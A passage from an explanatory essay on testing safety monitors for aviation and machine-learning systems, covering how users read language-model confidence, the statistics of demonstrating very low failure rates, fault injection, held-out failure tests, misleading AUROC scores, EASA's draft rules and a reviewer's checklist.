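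A status message that names the fault lets the pilot check the diagnosis against other evidence, unlike a bare command. Status messages are therefore better when the diagnosis is uncertain and there is time to check it. A command is better when the monitor almost always identifies the fault correctly, or when the pilot must respond within a second or two. The most useful status message also lists what still works, since an operator who knows only what has failed may stop using functions that are sound.

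### How people read a language model's confidence

A user of a language model usually has plenty of time but no separate indicator of how reliable an answer is. Users have to judge from the text itself, and they read confidence into features that have little to do with accuracy. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge how likely it was that models including GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o had answered multiple-choice and short-answer questions correctly.

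People who read the models' ordinary explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. The models' internal confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better than people did. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. The researchers then reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, so that doubtful answers came with an expression of doubt. People then overestimated accuracy less and came closer to matching the model's internal confidence at telling right answers from wrong ones.

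The improvement depends on the model expressing doubt about the answers that are more likely to be wrong. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 26 of them wrong, and writes "I'm not sure" before 40 answers that include 20 of the errors. A user who checks those 40 and accepts the rest is left with 6 wrong answers. If the model marked 40 answers at random, the user would check just as many but accept about 16 wrong ones. The models in the study are old, and later training can damage the internal signal, so a developer would have to repeat the comparison for each new model.

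The way a system words its doubt also affects users' trust and performance. For *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with answers from a simulated AI search engine. When the system expressed doubt in the first person ("I'm not sure, but..."), people were less confident in it and less likely to agree with it, and their own answers were more accurate. An impersonal version ("It's not clear, but...") had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. In *Confronting verbalized uncertainty*, Xu, Song and Lee (2025) found that a medium level of expressed uncertainty led to more trust and better performance than a high or low level.

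An explanation may not give the user the same chance to check a diagnosis as a status display gives a pilot. In a 2025 experiment with 308 people, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. A fluent argument for a wrong answer is still persuasive to someone who doesn't know the subject. People relied less on wrong answers when the response included sources, or when they noticed that its explanation contradicted itself.

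## Testing whether the monitor works

If a monitor has given no warning for years, the system may have stayed within its limits, or the monitor may not work. To tell which, engineers need cases in which the system did exceed its limits, and these are rare.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a failure has the same probability *p* in every trial and the trials are independent. The chance of no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a record that clean would occur only 5% of the time:

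(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*,

because −ln 0.05 is about 3. After 300 trials without a failure, the true rate could still be 1%. Showing that satellite guidance meets its integrity risk of 2 in 10 million per approach would take 15 million approaches without a dangerous error. At 1,000 approaches a day, that is 41 years. If one such error occurred, the total would rise to about 24 million approaches.

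The test is more practical if engineers treat the fault rate and the monitor's miss rate separately, since a dangerous error without an alert requires both a fault and a miss. If faults occur on 1 approach in 10,000, the monitor can miss 1 fault in 500 and still meet the requirement. Engineers could support that miss rate with 1,500 simulated faults and no misses, but they would also have to show that the assumed fault rate is right and that the simulated faults resemble real ones.

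Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), consider a system that is allowed to fail on only one in a billion 10-hour flights. Its mean time to failure is 10 billion hours. Testing one copy of the system until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

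Faster testing helps only if the system receives few inputs. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time is 1.14 million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second, 32 years for one that receives an input an hour, and 16 days for one that receives an input a month. An emergency shutdown system that acts only on rare demands is therefore easier to test than a flight controller. However, Butler and Finelli point out that checking whether each answer is correct often takes longer than producing it.

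Finding and fixing bugs does not avoid the problem, because the most frequent faults appear first. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives test data from a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total test time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. A fix can also introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one.

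They also calculate that, for an observer with no prior knowledge who has seen *t*₀ hours without a failure, the chance of a further *t* hours without one is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the software has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 without one and a 10% chance of running for another 9,000.

### Evidence from outside the tests

Developers often cite their methods and record as evidence that a system meets its requirement. If a method has met the requirement in all *n* of its earlier projects, Littlewood and Strigini's formula puts the chance that it will do so again at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is 11 in 12 after ten projects. The formula assumes that the projects are similar, and nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software.

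A mathematical proof can cover every input, but it applies to a description of the system. A proof that a drone will stop before a wall assumes a certain braking force, and it fails if the real brakes are weaker. Simple designs and small changes to trusted ones require fewer such assumptions. A monitor kept separate from the control system is also easier to analyse. Littlewood and Strigini think that combining all this evidence supports somewhat stronger claims but still falls far short of demonstrating a rate of one failure in a billion hours.

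Service data can eventually provide stronger evidence. If a fleet flies 15 million hours in a year without a monitor failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 2 per 10 million hours. But passengers will have relied on the monitor throughout that year, and the bound applies only to the same version in similar conditions.

Regulators have dealt with the gap in two ways. The aviation software standard that Littlewood and Strigini examined prescribed good development practice without requiring a measured failure rate. They objected that this approach requires a very low failure probability but accepts evidence that cannot establish it. British nuclear guidance instead set the assumed failure rate of safety-critical software at no better than one in 10,000 demands, however good the software looked, so separate safety mechanisms had to provide the rest of the protection. The British approach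 is the better model for a monitor, because about 30,000 demands without a failure can support a claim of one failure in 10,000.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini note that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that checks the answers is correct. They also reject the idea that one numerical limit applies to all systems, since some have only a few lines of code.

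Better statistics cannot replace the missing trials. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) suggests using a certified failure bound as the baseline for a runtime monitor, and using Hoeffding's inequality to calculate in advance how many tests are needed. To show with 99% confidence that the failure rate is at most one in a billion, the standard form of that inequality requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ tests. If no test fails, the exact calculation requires 4.6 billion, which is still too many for most physical systems.

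### From injected faults to service records

Fault injection means deliberately creating a fault, for example by freezing a sensor's value in the software. Engineers can repeat a rare fault thousands of times, vary its size and timing, and measure how long the monitor takes to respond. The results apply only to the kinds of fault injected and do not show how often those faults occur in service.

Tests can miss a flaw that appears only when faults occur at a particular interval. Reviews and simulations had missed the flaw on Qantas flight 72, which required a second spike 1.2 seconds after the first began. Suppose engineers inject pairs of spikes with random gaps of up to a minute, and only gaps within a particular tenth of a second trigger the flaw. Only 1 pair in 600 would reveal it, so a test of 100 pairs would miss it 85% of the time.

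Replaying recorded failures tests the monitor on real noise and on combinations of symptoms that an engineer might not invent. Boeing did this with several million 737 flight records. The number of failures in the records matters more than the number of flights. A monitor that catches all of 30 past failures could still miss about 10% of similar failures. The records may also lack failures that nobody noticed, or spikes too short for the recorder to capture. A recording also cannot show what would have happened if the crew had received a warning.

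For a learned monitor, engineers have to keep some failures out of training. If they choose these at random, the test cases may be near copies of the training cases, such as two recordings of the same bearing a minute apart. Holding out a whole kind of failure is a harder and more useful test. Suppose a monitor has 100 recordings of each of five kinds of gearbox damage:

| Test | Failures caught |
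|---|---|
| Random recordings of all five kinds | 98% |
| Held-out kind: worn bearing | 95% |
| Held-out kind: chipped tooth | 90% |
| Held-out kind: misaligned shaft | 85% |
| Held-out kind: loose mounting | 40% |
| Held-out kind: crack beneath the surface | 10% |

For each of the last five rows, the engineers train a new monitor without the kind of damage they will test it on. The average is 64%, but the worst row matters more if that kind of damage can destroy the gearbox. The sample size for predicting performance on a new kind of damage is five, not 500. Even a monitor that caught all five held-out kinds could miss up to 45% of new kinds, assuming the five are a random sample of the kinds that can occur.

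The next step is to run the monitor silently in service, recording its signals without showing them to the operator. This is the best way to measure false alarms, because the monitor receives real inputs as often as they actually occur. If the operator can tolerate one false alarm in 10,000 hours, 30,000 hours without a false alarm would show that the monitor meets the requirement. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would fly that many hours in about five weeks.

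Silent running gives much weaker evidence about misses. If the system crosses its limit once in 10,000 hours, about three crossings would occur in 30,000 hours. A monitor that caught all three could still miss up to 63% of crossings, at 95% confidence. Someone also has to find the crossings by other means. Before the test, the engineers should decide who will warn the crew if the silent monitor detects a real danger.

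Once the monitor is in use, its owner can track alarms, misses and response times to find out whether conditions have changed. If false alarms normally average 10 a month and follow a Poisson distribution, a month with 20 or more would occur by chance about 0.3% of the time. But when a pilot responds to an alarm and prevents a failure, the log shows an alarm without a failure, just as it does for a false alarm. Misses may leave no record unless someone investigates a sample of the cases with no alarm. Updating the monitor can change the rates of false alarms and misses, so the owner has to start new counts and repeat the earlier tests.

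### How good scores can mislead

Learned monitors can score well on tests because the foreign inputs are too easy to detect. Suppose a test of the turbine-blade software includes 900 pictures of animals and houses and 100 of new kinds of blade damage. A detector that catches 99% of the animals and houses and 40% of the new damage catches 93% overall. On an inspection bench, where animals and houses never appear, it would catch only 40% of foreign inputs. A reviewer should ask for a separate result for each kind of foreign input, as benchmark scores for near and far cases already suggest.

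Tuning on the test cases also inflates the result. Suppose engineers try 20 versions of a monitor on the same 50 failures, and each version really catches 80% of failures. If their errors are independent, the top-scoring version will appear to catch about 90% by luck. Choosing a threshold after seeing the test scores has a similar effect. The engineers should choose the version and threshold on one set of cases and report the result on a set they have not used before.

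A high AUROC can hide a third problem. Suppose a system crosses its limit in 100 out of a million hours, and the operator can tolerate at most one false alarm per 10,000 normal hours. Two monitors each have an AUROC of 0.95.

The first monitor's scores follow normal distributions with the same spread for normal hours and for crossings, so an AUROC of 0.95 means the two averages are 2.33 standard deviations apart. The second monitor scores 90 of the 100 crossings higher than any normal hour and scores the other 10 no differently from normal hours. Its AUROC is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95.

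| Permitted false-alarm rate | False alarms per million hours | First monitor catches | Second monitor catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 75 of 100 | about 90 of 100 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 50 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 22 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 8 of 100 | 90 of 100 |

At the required false-alarm rate (last row), the first monitor misses 92% of crossings, and only 8 of its 108 alarms are true. The AUROC averages over every possible false-alarm rate, and almost all of those rates are far too high for this operator. A reviewer needs the miss rate at the required false-alarm rate. Measuring it takes many normal cases, because a test with 10,000 of them would produce only one false alarm on average at that rate.

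### What regulators ask of machine learning

European aviation rules for machine learning were still in draft in late 2026. EASA published guidance in March 2024 for AI that assists people or cooperates with them under their oversight. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications in response to the EU's AI Act. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not responded to them by 10 September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

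In June, EASA (2026) also released a draft update to its guidance, with comments due by 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to cover reinforcement learning and advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent.

A paper that EASA (2026) presented to Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September lists questions for them to ask developers. Does the validation evidence cover normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions? How do alerts, override and training work, and is the expected human role realistic? How will the organisation detect declining performance, changes in the data and unexpected behaviour after deployment? These questions are sensible, but unlike the requirements for satellite navigation, they set no numerical limit on misses or false alarms.

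*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) explains that EASA's guidance also requires developers to demonstrate complete coverage of the operational design domain, with no critical gaps. The number of cases grows quickly. Ten conditions, each divided into ten ranges, give 10 billion combinations, which would take 317 years to simulate at one per second. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), EASA gives only limited guidance on turning assumptions about operation into requirements for the learned component. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a review which found that formal verification, runtime monitoring and architectural constraints each meet only some of the objectives for certification, so developers cannot rely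 on a single technique.

### A reviewer's checklist

| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Which competence limits can the monitor detect? | A list of limits, the measurement used for each, and the limits that nobody monitors |
| What does the monitor share with the system it judges? | A trace of every input, power supply, program and data source, with results from disabling each one |
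| How often does it miss when the system fails? | The number of failures and misses for each kind of failure, with a 95% upper bound |
| How does it perform on unfamiliar kinds of failure? | A result for each held-out kind, including the worst |
| How many false alarms will the operator get? | False alarms per hour of silent running, at the threshold planned for service |
| What share of alarms will be true? | A calculation from the base rate, hit rate and false-alarm rate |
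| Why is the threshold where it is? | The costs of a miss and a false alarm, and results on cases that played no part in the choice |
| Will the warning come early enough? | Measured times from the first sign of trouble to the completed action, including slow responses |
| Will the operator do the right thing? | Trials with true alarms, false alarms and messages that name the wrong cause |
| What happens when the monitor stops working? | A test that removes each input, and the message the operator then receives |
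| Which assumptions could make it wrong? | A written list, with a test in which each assumption is false |
| Who will discover misses after release? | A named person, a sample of silent cases to investigate, and a record of failures without alarms |
| Does the evidence apply to this version? | A list of changes since the tests, and the results of repeating them |
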